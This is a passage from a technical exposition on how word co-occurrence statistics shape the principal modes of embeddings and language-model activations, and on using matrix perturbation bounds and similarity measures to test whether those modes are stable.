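C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

is greater than 1. When the term in square brackets equals 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties in a table of 1,000 by 1,600 has C = 1.26, so the network can learn it although it covers only 0.1% of the table.

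After training, item i has the coordinate √a·vᵢ along a mode in the hidden layer, up to a rotation that depends on the random initial weights. The data therefore determine the mode's strength a and its pattern v over the items, but not its direction in representation space, which can differ between training runs.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same approach to a simplified model that predicts the next token. The loss affects the order in which the network learns the modes, and a suitably weighted squared error makes it learn them all simultaneously. Language models normally train on cross-entropy instead, and the exact curves above don't apply to that loss.

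### Eigenmodes of word co-occurrence

Nobody hands a language model a table of animals and their properties. What it gets is text, and the simplest relevant statistic of text is how often two words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together within a short window, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* has the entries

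M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is the difference between the actual co-occurrence and the co-occurrence expected if the words were independent, divided by the average of the two. For words that co-occur about as often as expected by chance, it is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), the association measure in Levy and Goldberg's result on word2vec.

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | M* | Logarithm |
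|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −∞ |
| Half as often | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times as often | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10 times as often | 1.64 | 2.30 |

Levy and Goldberg's result does not determine which modes of the logarithm table the word vectors keep. The vectors have a few hundred dimensions and the vocabulary has many thousands of words, so most of the modes must be dropped. Keeping the r strongest modes does not reproduce word2vec, because a least-squares fit uses too much of its capacity on pairs that almost never co-occur. For these pairs the logarithm tends to minus infinity, whereas M* falls no lower than −2.

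Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer the question for a close relative of word2vec. They replace its loss with a fourth-order approximation around zero, use the same matrix W for a word and for its neighbours, and choose the weights of the word pairs so that every pair counts equally. Completing the square then turns the loss into

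(g/4) ‖WWᵀ − M*‖² + constant

where g is a constant. The best W with d dimensions contains the d strongest positive eigenmodes of M*, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, again up to a rotation. Training from small initial weights adds the modes one after another along S-shaped curves, and a mode with eigenvalue λ takes a time proportional to 1/λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. Unlike the earlier theory of linear networks, this result doesn't need uncorrelated inputs.

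On 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model and ordinary word2vec learned similar features in a similar order and did about equally well on standard tests such as word analogies. Each of the strongest modes corresponded to a recognisable topic. The theory's main restriction is that it assumes equal weighting. With arbitrary weights, the problem is a weighted factorisation, which is NP-hard in general, and the theory no longer identifies the modes that training will find. The close match with word2vec is empirical evidence, not a proof, and suggests that this restriction matters little in practice.

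If the result holds, semantic modes have a fairly simple origin in text where a distinction in meaning governs which words occur together. The next step is to work out which modes a given kind of meaning should produce.

### Taxonomies

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) assume that words co-occur more often the closer they are in a taxonomy. They measure closeness in WordNet, a database that links nouns by the relation "is a" (an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal). They write the assumption as M*ᵢⱼ = f(d), where d is the number of links between words i and j, and f is positive and decreasing.

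Take a tree of seven words, with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, and "bird", "fish", "tree" and "flower" at the bottom. Swapping "bird" and "fish" leaves all the distances unchanged, so the pattern that sets +1 on "bird" and −1 on "fish" is an eigenvector. The two contributions cancel at every other word, and its eigenvalue is f(0) − f(2). For the split between animals and plants, start with only the words "animal" and "plant". They are also two links apart, so the contrast between them again gives f(0) − f(2). Including the four words at the bottom turns this number into the corner of a 2 × 2 matrix:

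| | Animal against plant | Bird and fish against tree and flower |
|---|---|---|
| Animal against plant | f(0) − f(2) | √2 (f(1) − f(3)) |
| Bird and fish against tree and flower | √2 (f(1) − f(3)) | f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) |

The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than any of its diagonal entries, and here it is strictly larger because f(1) exceeds f(3). The broad split is therefore always stronger than the fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove that in binary trees of any depth, the leading split at each node gets stronger with the height of the subtree below it. Splits of equal height are degenerate, like the two fine splits of the four words.

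The curve they fitted to organism words, f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235d), gives the following values for the seven-word tree:

| Mode | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Animal, bird and fish against plant, tree and flower | 2.71 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Tree against flower | 1.80 |
| Organism against the four most specific words | 1.73 |

The last row reflects a taxonomy's second dimension, from general to specific. The theorem does not determine where modes along this dimension rank among the splits.

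To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled binary trees of depth three, each with 15 words, from many parts of WordNet, taking up to 5,000 trees per root word. They excluded words with more than one sense among the candidates. For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the strongest predicted modes with the space spanned by the strongest actual modes, which avoids comparing arbitrary axes within a degenerate group. Word vectors built from Wikipedia-style co-occurrence counts matched the predictions much better than a baseline with the vectors shuffled among the words.

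The more interesting test used the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, Google's language model. Nava and Wyart centred and whitened these vectors with the mean and covariance of the whole vocabulary, so the variance of the chosen words could still differ across directions. The predicted modes again matched the observed ones much better than the shuffled baseline did, and results were similar without whitening. In the organism example, the first mode had the same sign for all the words, the second separated animals from plants, and the third and fourth made finer splits.

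Shuffling is a fairly lenient control, however, because it destroys every relation between words and vectors. Any model that gives related words more similar vectors has an advantage over it. The result is therefore good evidence that the dominant modes of these small word sets follow the taxonomy, but weaker evidence for the particular curve f. The trees also simplify language, since real taxonomies are rarely binary and many common words are ambiguous.

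Kiho Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch had reported that the step from a parent concept to its child, such as from animal to bird, is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. They argued that this lets a model change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart obtain nearly the same angles from vectors computed with the fitted curve alone, so the presence of this geometry is not evidence that the model developed it for that purpose, though it may still be useful to the model.

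### Months, years and maps

Some words fall along a scale or around a circle rather than in a tree. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes words whose co-occurrence depends only on their separation in time or space. For instance, January and February should co-occur about as often as November and December, after adjusting for how often each word appears.

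For the twelve months, M* then has the same entry C(d) for every pair that is d months apart, with December next to January. Multiply this matrix by a wave that goes round k times a year, cos(2πki/12). The entry for month i is the sum of C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12) over all separations d. Expanding the cosine gives one term with cos(2πki/12) and one with sin(2πki/12), and the second vanishes because C(d) = C(−d). The wave is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

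λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so for k from 1 to 5 the modes come in degenerate pairs. Plotting one member of a pair against the other gives a circle.

In a made-up example, C is 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring months, 0.2 for months two apart and 0 otherwise. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 2.4, but subtracting the mean removes it. The two once-a-year waves have eigenvalues of 2.07 each, and together they account for 43% of the remaining variance. The two twice-a-year waves have eigenvalues of 1.3 each and together account for 27%. PC1 and PC2 therefore place the months on a circle in calendar order. PC3 adds a wave of twice the frequency, which bends the circle into a saddle.

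Slow waves dominate because co-occurrence changes gradually with separation, falling off roughly exponentially in the data. For a scale with two ends, such as the years from 1700 to 2020, the modes are still sinusoids but no longer complete a whole number of cycles. Plotting two of them against each other gives an open curve, and the weaker modes add ripples. A linear decoder can read the year from a handful of components because it can combine sinusoids to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. The squared error falls roughly as 1/r, where r is the number of components.

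Karkada and Korchinski's team compared these predictions with word vectors from English Wikipedia (25,000 words and 2.7 billion tokens) and with residual stream activations in Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". In both the word vectors and the activations, months formed circles and years formed open, rippled curves. For the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced, the team numerically diagonalised a matrix based on map distances. Its strongest modes varied slowly across the map, as did those of the word vectors, Gemma 2 2B and a separate text embedding model.

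The comparison also shows other influences on the modes. "May" distorted the circle in the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the team left it out when computing the axes. The timeline has kinks at the years of the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles on them. Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, which makes 1735 resemble 1835. Its first mode for the states separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. The team dropped this mode from the comparison, which was reasonable for testing the geographical prediction, but the dominant mode of that matrix was about spelling.

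The formulas also require M* to have no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia it has about as many negative as positive ones. As a result, the theory usually gets the absolute sizes of the modes wrong, although their relative sizes and frequencies are about right.

The circle is dominant when PCA runs on the months alone, but in the full vocabulary the strongest modes are broad topics, and the time of year is a weaker one. Other words also vary with the season. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" and "beach" more with "August". The team uses this shared seasonality to explain why the circle survives even after they remove the co-occurrences among the months themselves.

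*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result for circles to any group of transformations that leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged. It proves that the coordinates of the word vectors are then entries of the group's irreducible representations, the smallest building blocks for representing the group as matrices. The coordinates are sinusoids for shifts around a circle, and spherical harmonics, the corresponding waves on a sphere, for rotations of a sphere.

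In a corpus of 17 million tokens, the calendar distance between two months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in M* across pairs of months. After a best-fit rotation within each plane, the first four components matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.96, against 0.35 with shuffled labels, a control that a picture of a circle lacks. Successive months were a median of 31 degrees apart in the first plane, compared with 30 degrees in a perfect circle.

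Storan and colleagues' most original test uses the 24 major and minor chords of music, which have a symmetry that combines transposition with exchanging major and minor. In 371 chorales by Bach, this symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in chord co-occurrence. The predicted arrangement, two interleaved circles, matches the chord vectors with a cosine of 0.98. A transformer trained on chord sequences has a similar arrangement, with a cosine of 0.91. They also report spherical harmonics for stars and other celestial objects in five of seven language models. The agreement is weaker in word vectors from four astronomy books, where the average cosine is 0.55.

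### Modes of the text itself

The theory so far treats text as a collection of word pairs and ignores their order, whereas a language model learns to predict what comes next. Chen and Murfet factorise a table of contexts and continuations, which corresponds to this task. They estimated the table from the Pile, a large collection of English text, for contexts and continuations of one to three tokens.

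The strongest modes have little to do with topics. For single-token contexts, the top mode links words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" to a comma. For two-token contexts, the seventh mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the word "to". Others link an opening bracket and its contents to the closing bracket, or involve line breaks. Chen and Murfet left out the weighting by frequency in these experiments, so n contexts that always lead to the same token form a mode of strength √n. The "to" mode's strength of 46 therefore corresponds to roughly 2,100 different contexts.

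The same kind of text can therefore have topical modes in one table and grammatical modes in another. M* divides out the frequency of each word and uses a wide window, which favours topics. The table of continuations favours whatever makes the next token certain, and punctuation and fixed phrases do this best. A transformer's training objective is closer to the table of continuations. This is consistent with the taxonomies in Gemma 2B, because those tests selected nouns in advance. But the theory gives no reason to expect the dominant modes of a transformer's activations on ordinary text to distinguish between kinds of things.

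Chen and Murfet also ask how many of these modes affect measurements of a trained model. They study the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε decreases, the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. In a regular statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, and it is smaller when many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Researchers estimate it by taking noisy gradient steps from the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises.

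Their theorem compares such a run on the real distribution of text with a run on a simplified distribution without the small modes. When both runs use the same random noise, they stay close together with high probability, so the estimated coefficient mostly describes the simplified distribution. This result depends on the gradient being nearly the same for both distributions near the trained weights. Chen and Murfet assume this condition and find it plausible because a network has limited capacity to memorise rare patterns and because, as in Saxe's theory, fine distinctions are hard to learn before coarse ones. The argument also requires large batches of data at each step, which they describe as a weakness. If the condition holds, the estimated coefficient can barely reflect the small modes, but those modes can still affect the model's output on the rare texts where they occur.

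### Phantom oscillations and the step to transformers

PCA produces sinusoidal modes very readily, so finding them in a neural network is less informative than it may seem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience. When signals are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, their principal components oscillate even if the underlying system does not. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives components that also correspond to Fourier waves for physical systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere. The calculation for the months explains why, since it used only the fact that similarity depends on separation. It would work equally well for temperatures along a metal rod.

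This objection is compatible with the account of Karkada and Korchinski's team, who themselves attribute the waves to a symmetry in the statistics, but it limits what we can infer from seeing a wave. An open curve for the years shows little more than that nearby years have similar vectors. A closed circle for the months is somewhat more informative, because a merely smooth sequence would leave January and December at opposite ends. Matching the relative sizes of several modes to a curve measured in the text is stronger evidence still. None of this shows that the model uses the circle, for example to work out which month comes five months after November. Testing that requires moving a representation around the circle and checking whether the answer changes to match.

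The other limitation is that the theorems cover simpler models than the ones people generally use. Saxe's results cover linear networks, and the results on M* cover models like word2vec. In the tests on taxonomies, months, years and states, the "word2vec" vectors were computed by diagonalising M* directly, not by training. These tests therefore show only whether the text has the assumed statistics. The claim that training would find the same modes relies on the 2025 theorem and its experiments. For transformers, the only evidence is that their representations empirically match the predictions.

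One explanation for the match is that language models learn simple statistics, such as which words go together, before more complicated ones, and then build on them. This is plausible, and it would explain why models with different architectures end up with similar modes. But nobody has derived it from the training of a transformer, and word pairs can't explain some observations. For example, when a prompt makes it clear that "May" is a month, the month representations in Gemma 2 2B become more circular from one layer to the next, but a co-occurrence table has the same row for "May" in every context.

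## Theory: when a mode survives a perturbation, and how to measure it

The theory of training derives modes from idealised similarities, such as a co-occurrence that depends only on the distance between two words in a taxonomy. Real text departs from this ideal, and a finite sample of activations differs from the distribution it comes from. Matrix perturbation theory bounds how far such departures can move a mode. A small change to the matrix always changes the strengths of its modes only slightly, but it can turn their directions by a large angle unless a spectral gap separates those modes from their neighbours.

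### Bounds on strength and direction

Let E be the change to a matrix X, so that the new matrix is X̂ = X + E. The usual measure of its size is the spectral norm ‖E‖, which is the largest singular value of E and the most by which E can stretch a vector of length 1. Weyl's inequality, which *Optimality of Gradient-MUSIC for spectral estimation* (2025) uses in this form, limits the change in every singular value:

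|σ̂ₖ − σₖ| ≤ ‖E‖

The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix obey the same inequality. The inequality requires no gap between values and no assumption about E, but it limits the absolute change in each value, not the relative change. If ‖E‖ is 1% of the largest singular value, the strength of the first mode changes by at most 1%, but a mode only 1% as strong as the first may vanish.

A small change to a matrix can still turn its leading eigenvector by a large angle. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives an example with two 2 × 2 matrices. The first has 1 + ε and 1 − ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its leading eigenvector is (1, 0). The second has ones on the diagonal and ε elsewhere, so its leading eigenvector points along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away however small ε is. The change has norm about 1.4ε, which is small compared with the matrix but not compared with the gap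 of 2ε between the first matrix's eigenvalues.

The Davis–Kahan theorem turns this comparison into a bound for symmetric matrices, such as a covariance matrix or a table of similarities. Choose one mode or a group of neighbouring modes. Let δ be the smallest distance between the range of the group's unperturbed eigenvalues and the perturbed eigenvalues of all the other modes. Then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

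where θ is the largest angle between the group's old subspace and its new one. The denominator mixes eigenvalues from before and after the change, which is inconvenient for anyone who knows only one of the two matrices. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that uses only the unperturbed gap. For a single mode j it reads

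sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

The factor of 2 comes from Weyl's inequality, because the other eigenvalues can move towards λⱼ by up to ‖E‖. If ‖E‖ is less than half the gap, δ is still at least half the gap. If ‖E‖ is larger, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the bound holds trivially. For a group of modes, only the gaps above and below the whole group matter, so for the r strongest modes only the gap below the rth matters. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses the theorem for the r strongest modes.

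The factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general. Yu and colleagues change a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 into one with entries 2 − ε and 2. The gap is 2 and the change has norm 1 + ε, but the leading eigenvector turns by 90 degrees. Nava and Wyart state the theorem with the unperturbed gap but without the factor of 2, and this example shows that version is false. The missing factor matters little for small perturbations, where δ is close to the unperturbed gap, and their conclusion about which modes to compare does not depend on it.

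Wedin's theorem does the same job for the singular vectors of a rectangular matrix, such as an embedding table. *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) points out that its gap is between singular values instead of eigenvalues, and that it covers the left and right singular subspaces together. It therefore limits changes in both the item patterns and the directions in representation space. For the r strongest modes, δ is the smallest perturbed singular value inside the group minus the largest unperturbed one outside it, as *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) sets out. Weyl's inequality again gives a version in unperturbed quantities, valid when the denominator is positive:

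sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁ − ‖E‖)

Eigenvalue gaps and singular-value gaps are not interchangeable. Below the animal–plant mode of the four words, the gap is 0.6 in eigenvalues and 0.34 in singular values. A change of size ‖E‖ in X can change XXᵀ by as much as (2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖. The singular-vector theorem by Yu and colleagues gives a bound with the factor 2σ₁ + ‖E‖ in its numerator and differences of squared singular values in its denominator. One massive activation makes σ₁ very large and can make this bound too large to be informative, even if the semantic modes do not move.

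*Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives a sharper form of the Davis–Kahan bound that helps in such cases. It replaces ‖E‖ in the numerator with ‖EU‖, where the columns of U are the group's unperturbed modes, so only the part of the change that acts on those modes counts. In the earlier example of four words and a beginning-of-sequence token of length 20, lengthening that token by 1% raises the first eigenvalue by 6.4. This is more than ten times the gap of 0.6 below the animal–plant mode, so the bound with ‖E‖ is useless. But the change acts only on the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, −4), which is perpendicular to the animal–plant pattern, so ‖EU‖ is zero and the animal–plant mode does not change.

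### The four words, perturbed

Now leave out the outlier and change the similarities between the words. Raise canary–oak and salmon–rose by a small amount e, and lower canary–rose and salmon–oak by the same amount:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 + e | 0.2 − e |
| Salmon | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 − e | 0.2 + e |
| Oak | 0.2 + e | 0.2 − e | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rose | 0.2 − e | 0.2 + e | 0.5 | 1 |

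Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, −1, −1) still gives 1.1 in the animal rows and −1.1 in the plant rows, because e cancels in each row. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0), the old contrast between canary and salmon, gives 0.5 in the canary row but also 2e in the oak row, so it is no longer an eigenvector. The new eigenvectors are (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

| Old mode | Eigenvalue | New mode | Eigenvalue | Turn |
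|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.9 | Uniform | 1.9 | 0° |
| Animal against plant | 1.1 | Animal against plant | 1.1 | 0° |
| Canary against salmon | 0.5 | Canary and oak against salmon and rose | 0.5 + 2e | 45° |
| Oak against rose | 0.5 | Canary and rose against salmon and oak | 0.5 − 2e | 45° |

For any e above zero, however small, the two fine modes turn by 45 degrees and become mixtures without an obvious meaning. The plane they span does not move, so adding the two new patterns together still gives the contrast between the canary and the salmon.

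For e = 0.01, the change has norm 2e = 0.02. Dividing this by the unperturbed gap of 0.6 gives 0.033, or 1.9 degrees, which is a good approximation to the limit for the animal–plant mode. The perturbation moves one of the fine modes up to 0.52, so the exact Davis–Kahan denominator is 1.1 − 0.52 = 0.58 and the limit is 2.0 degrees. The version of the theorem that uses only the unperturbed gap doubles the numerator, which gives a limit of 3.8 degrees. The same figure applies to the plane of the two fine modes, because the same gap separates it from the rest. Each fine mode on its own has a gap of zero, so the theorems give no limit for it.

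The perturbation did not rotate the animal–plant mode, but a different one with the same norm would. Raising the canary's similarity to both plants by 0.01 and lowering the salmon's by the same amount rotates the mode by about 1.4 degrees, not far below the limit.

Modes can also turn by large angles when their eigenvalues are only nearly equal. If oak and rose had a similarity of 0.48, their contrast would have eigenvalue 0.52, and a gap of 0.02 would separate the two fine modes. The angle θ by which they mix would satisfy tan 2θ = 4e/0.02. An e of 0.001 would turn them by 6 degrees, 0.01 by 32 degrees and 0.1 by 44 degrees. A single mode is therefore worth following only if its gap is large compared with the perturbation. We have to compare degenerate or nearly degenerate modes as a group, which is why Nava and Wyart compare whole subspaces.

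### Random changes turn modes less

The theorems cover the worst case, in which E takes the most damaging form. Guaranteeing a sine below 0.01 can then require a gap of about 157 times ‖E‖ under the version of the theorem that Tran and Vu (2025) start from in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) notes that Wedin's bound becomes loose or uninformative when the gap is too small relative to the noise.

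For a group of the p strongest modes, Tran and Vu prove a bound that behaves, apart from constants, a logarithm and a factor for the rank, like

‖E‖/λₚ + x/(λₚ − λₚ₊₁)

The bound now divides the full norm ‖E‖ by the eigenvalue, which is usually much larger than the gap. It divides only x by the gap, where x is the largest coupling |uᵢᵀEuⱼ| that E creates among the leading modes. The proof assumes a gap of at least 4‖E‖.

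The difference can be large. A symmetric 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix with independent entries of variance 1 has a norm of about 2√4096 = 128, but the coupling it creates between two given modes is typically about 1. If this noise is added to a matrix with eigenvalues 6,000 and 5,400 and the rest near zero, the worst-case bound for the first mode is 2 × 128/600 = 0.43, or 25 degrees. The actual turn is roughly 0.6 degrees, which combines a tilt of about 1/600 towards the second mode with tilts of about 1/6,000 towards each of the other 4,094 directions. Tran and Vu's constant of 24 is too large for their bound to guarantee such a small angle here, but the bound's two terms correspond to the same two sources of tilt.

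We have no reason to expect fine-tuning to behave like random noise, since gradients depend on the model's activations and weights. Its changes may fall mostly on the strong modes or mostly outside them. The random case is therefore a baseline for experiments and does not predict their outcome.

### Sampling noise

Every set of modes computed from activations already contains one perturbation, because the analyst has only a sample. The spiked covariance model is the standard way to calculate its effect. Suppose that activations have variance 1 in every direction except one, where they have variance 1 + ℓ. The analyst collects n activations in d dimensions and runs PCA. Write γ = d/n for the number of dimensions per sample. When n and d are both large, the squared cosine between PC1 and the true direction approaches

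cos²θ = (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ) if ℓ > √γ, and 0 otherwise

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) presents this formula as the classical benchmark for high-dimensional PCA. Below the threshold, the first sample mode carries no information about the true direction, although the software still returns a PC1. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) notes that this effect is also called "retarded learning": adding samples does not help until their number passes a critical value. *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) gives that value as γ = ℓ², or n = d/ℓ².

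With as many samples as dimensions and an excess variance of 2, the squared cosine is (1 − 1/4)/(1 + 1/2) = 0.5. With ten times as many samples, it is (1 − 0.025)/(1 + 0.05) = 0.93.

| Dimensions per sample γ | Excess variance ℓ | Squared cosine | Angle to the true direction | Angle between two independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.93 | 16° | 22° |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 45° | 60° |
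| 4 | 2 | 0 | 90° | 90° |
| 20.5 | 10 | 0.26 | 59° | 75° |

The last column follows from the one before it. When there are many dimensions, the errors of two independent samples are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between their PC1s is about the product of each PC1's cosine with the true direction. Two identical models could therefore appear to have PC1s 60 degrees apart if an experimenter used a fresh sample for each, with one activation per dimension.

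The last row of the table is the earlier example of 200 concept means in 4,096 dimensions. PC1 has an expected eigenvalue of (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ) = 33.5, above the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 30.5. PC1 would therefore pass the test for being more than noise, even though it would point 59 degrees away from the true direction.

*A Guide for Sparse PCA* reports that, for a fixed excess variance, the estimated direction becomes exact only if γ goes to zero. Modes of equal strength again have to be treated as a group. *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017) shows that, for very strong modes, the sample directions of such a group lie close to the subspace spanned by the true directions.

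The formula is optimistic for language models in one respect, because it treats the samples as independent, and tokens from the same text are not independent. Real activations also vary by different amounts in different directions, so the exact threshold does not apply. Splitting the documents into two halves and comparing the modes of each half gives a direct estimate of the sampling error.

### Measures of stability

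The part of a mode to compare depends on whether the two matrices share coordinates. Matrices taken before and after a small edit to a model's weights do, so their directions vⱼ can be compared directly. Two models trained from different random seeds have unrelated coordinates, so the analyst has to compare the item patterns uⱼ or fit a rotation from one space to the other.

In the table below, A and B each have k columns, which form orthonormal bases of the old and new subspaces, respectively. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

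| Measure | Definition | Value for unrelated modes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cosine | Size of v·v̂ after matching the modes | 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions | Whether a mode only turned within its group |
| Mean principal angle | Average of θᵢ, where cos θᵢ = σᵢ(AᵀB) | 88.7° for up to 3 of some 4,000 dimensions | Strengths, and how the data vary within the subspaces |
| g(k) | ‖AᵀB‖_F² / k | k/d | Which directions changed |
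| Projector distance | ‖AAᵀ − BBᵀ‖ | Close to 1 | How many directions stayed the same |
| Bootstrap agreement | Median g(k) over pairs of resamples | Above k/d, even for pure noise | Errors that the resamples share |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Similarity of two tables of similarities | Up to about 0.2 | Changes in weak modes |

The first measure uses an absolute value because a mode's sign is arbitrary. Matching pairs each old mode with the most similar new mode, using each new mode only once, which raises the similarity expected by chance. The best of 100 random directions in 4,096 dimensions has an absolute cosine of about 0.04 with a given direction. For patterns over only 15 words, the absolute cosine between two random patterns averages 0.21 even before matching.

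Principal angles measure how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other, regardless of the basis chosen for each. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions orthogonal to those already chosen in each subspace. The baseline of 88.7 degrees comes from *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026). This baseline depends on the subspaces' dimensions. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have a mean angle of about 82 degrees and a smallest angle of about 72 degrees.

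Nava and Wyart compare predicted and observed modes using g(k), the average squared cosine of the principal angles. Because g(k) always reaches 1 when k equals the number of available dimensions, they subtract a baseline that rises in the same way, k/15 for trees of 15 words. A badly placed cut-off can also falsely suggest that the modes have changed. For the four centred words before and after the perturbation by e, g(1) and g(3) are both 1. If the software returned canary against salmon as the second mode before the perturbation, however, g(2) is only 0.75, close to the chance value of 0.67, because the cut-off separates the two modes of the degenerate pair.

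The projector distance equals the sine of the largest principal angle, so it is the natural measure to use with the theorems. It depends only on the direction that changes most, whereas g(k) averages over all k directions. If one direction in a ten-dimensional subspace changes completely and nine stay the same, the projector distance is 1, its maximum, while g(10) is 0.9. Reporting both is easy and keeps the choice of measure from misleading readers.

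To measure bootstrap agreement, the analyst repeats the analysis on resamples drawn with replacement from the original items. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this with matched prompts in English and a second language, and take the median of g(k) over pairs of resamples. Each resample contains about 63% of the original items, so two resamples share many items and agree more than two fresh samples would. High agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a subspace is reliable, though low agreement is good evidence that it is unreliable. Splitting the items into disjoint halves avoids the overlap but makes each sample smaller.

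CKA compares two representations through their centred similarity matrices K and K̂. It multiplies matching entries, sums the products and divides by ‖K‖_F ‖K̂‖_F. The representations need not share coordinates or have equal dimensions, so CKA suits comparisons between different models. Each pair of modes contributes in proportion to the product of their eigenvalues, so strong modes dominate the result. For the four words with e = 0.01, CKA is 0.9998 although two modes have turned by 45 degrees. This is reasonable, since the similarities have barely changed. With the outlier of length 20 added, however, shuffling the labels of all four words still leaves CKA above 0.9999.

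These measures can disagree. Park and colleagues trained two linear classifiers on the residual stream of models answering multiple-choice questions, one to predict the correct answer and the other to predict the model's answer. In late layers, the mean angle between the two classifiers' subspaces was almost 90 degrees, close to the random baseline, while CKA between the activations projected onto them was between 0.4 and 0.8. They attribute this to the uneven variance of the residual stream, which can keep projections onto two nearly perpendicular subspaces correlated. A large angle between two subspaces therefore does not show that they carry unrelated information about the inputs.

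### A protocol for testing stability

The theorems and baselines suggest a way to run a stability test so that its result is hard to misread.

1. Choose the modes, their groups and their labels before applying the perturbation. Put the boundary of each group at a gap that is clearly larger than the sampling error. Saha and colleagues look for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values, but the theorems depend on differences. A drop from 0.02 to 0.01 is a ratio of 2 and still a tiny gap.

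2. Apply the perturbation at several sizes, including zero. At size zero, the only difference should be a fresh sample, which shows how much the modes move anyway. Plot the angle against ‖E‖ divided by the group's gap, so that results from different layers and models are comparable. Above a ratio of one half, the bound with the unperturbed gap no longer guarantees anything.

3. Follow each group by its subspace, since its rank can change. Suppose the similarity between every animal and every plant rises from 0.2 to 0.55. The animal–plant pattern remains an exact eigenvector, but its eigenvalue falls from 1.1 to 0.4, below the 0.5 of the fine modes. Comparing the old PC1 with the new PC1 gives a cosine of 0, although no subspace has moved. Matching groups from one step to the next solves this problem, and groups that come too close to each other should be merged until they separate.

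4. Compare the last step with the first as well. Small turns can add up, as Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, found for the main direction in which a small transformer's weights moved during training. Between neighbouring windows of training, this direction had an average absolute cosine of about 0.8. Between the early and late phases, the cosine was 0.32, which is a turn of 71 degrees.

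5. Repeat the test with random perturbations of equal size. Equal Frobenius norm is not enough. A change that consists of a single mode has a spectral norm equal to its Frobenius norm, while for random noise in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix the spectral norm is about 32 times smaller. Multiplying the actual change E by a random rotation on each side keeps all its singular values and so matches both norms. If E turns a mode much further than these rotated copies do, its effect depends on its particular directions and not just on its size.

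6. Report direction, strength and label separately, because any one of them can change alone. When the animal–plant mode dropped below the fine modes in step 3, only its strength changed. If the salmon and the oak exchange vectors instead, every direction and every singular value stays the same, but the mode that used to separate animals from plants now separates the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose.

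## Observation: the dominant modes of embeddings and activations

Before testing whether a trained network's strongest modes are stable, researchers have to find out what those modes contain. The answer depends heavily on which matrix they decompose. When researchers score word embeddings on scales of meaning, the first mode runs from bad to good, much as it does in human ratings. The first mode of raw activations in the middle layers mostly measures each vector's length.

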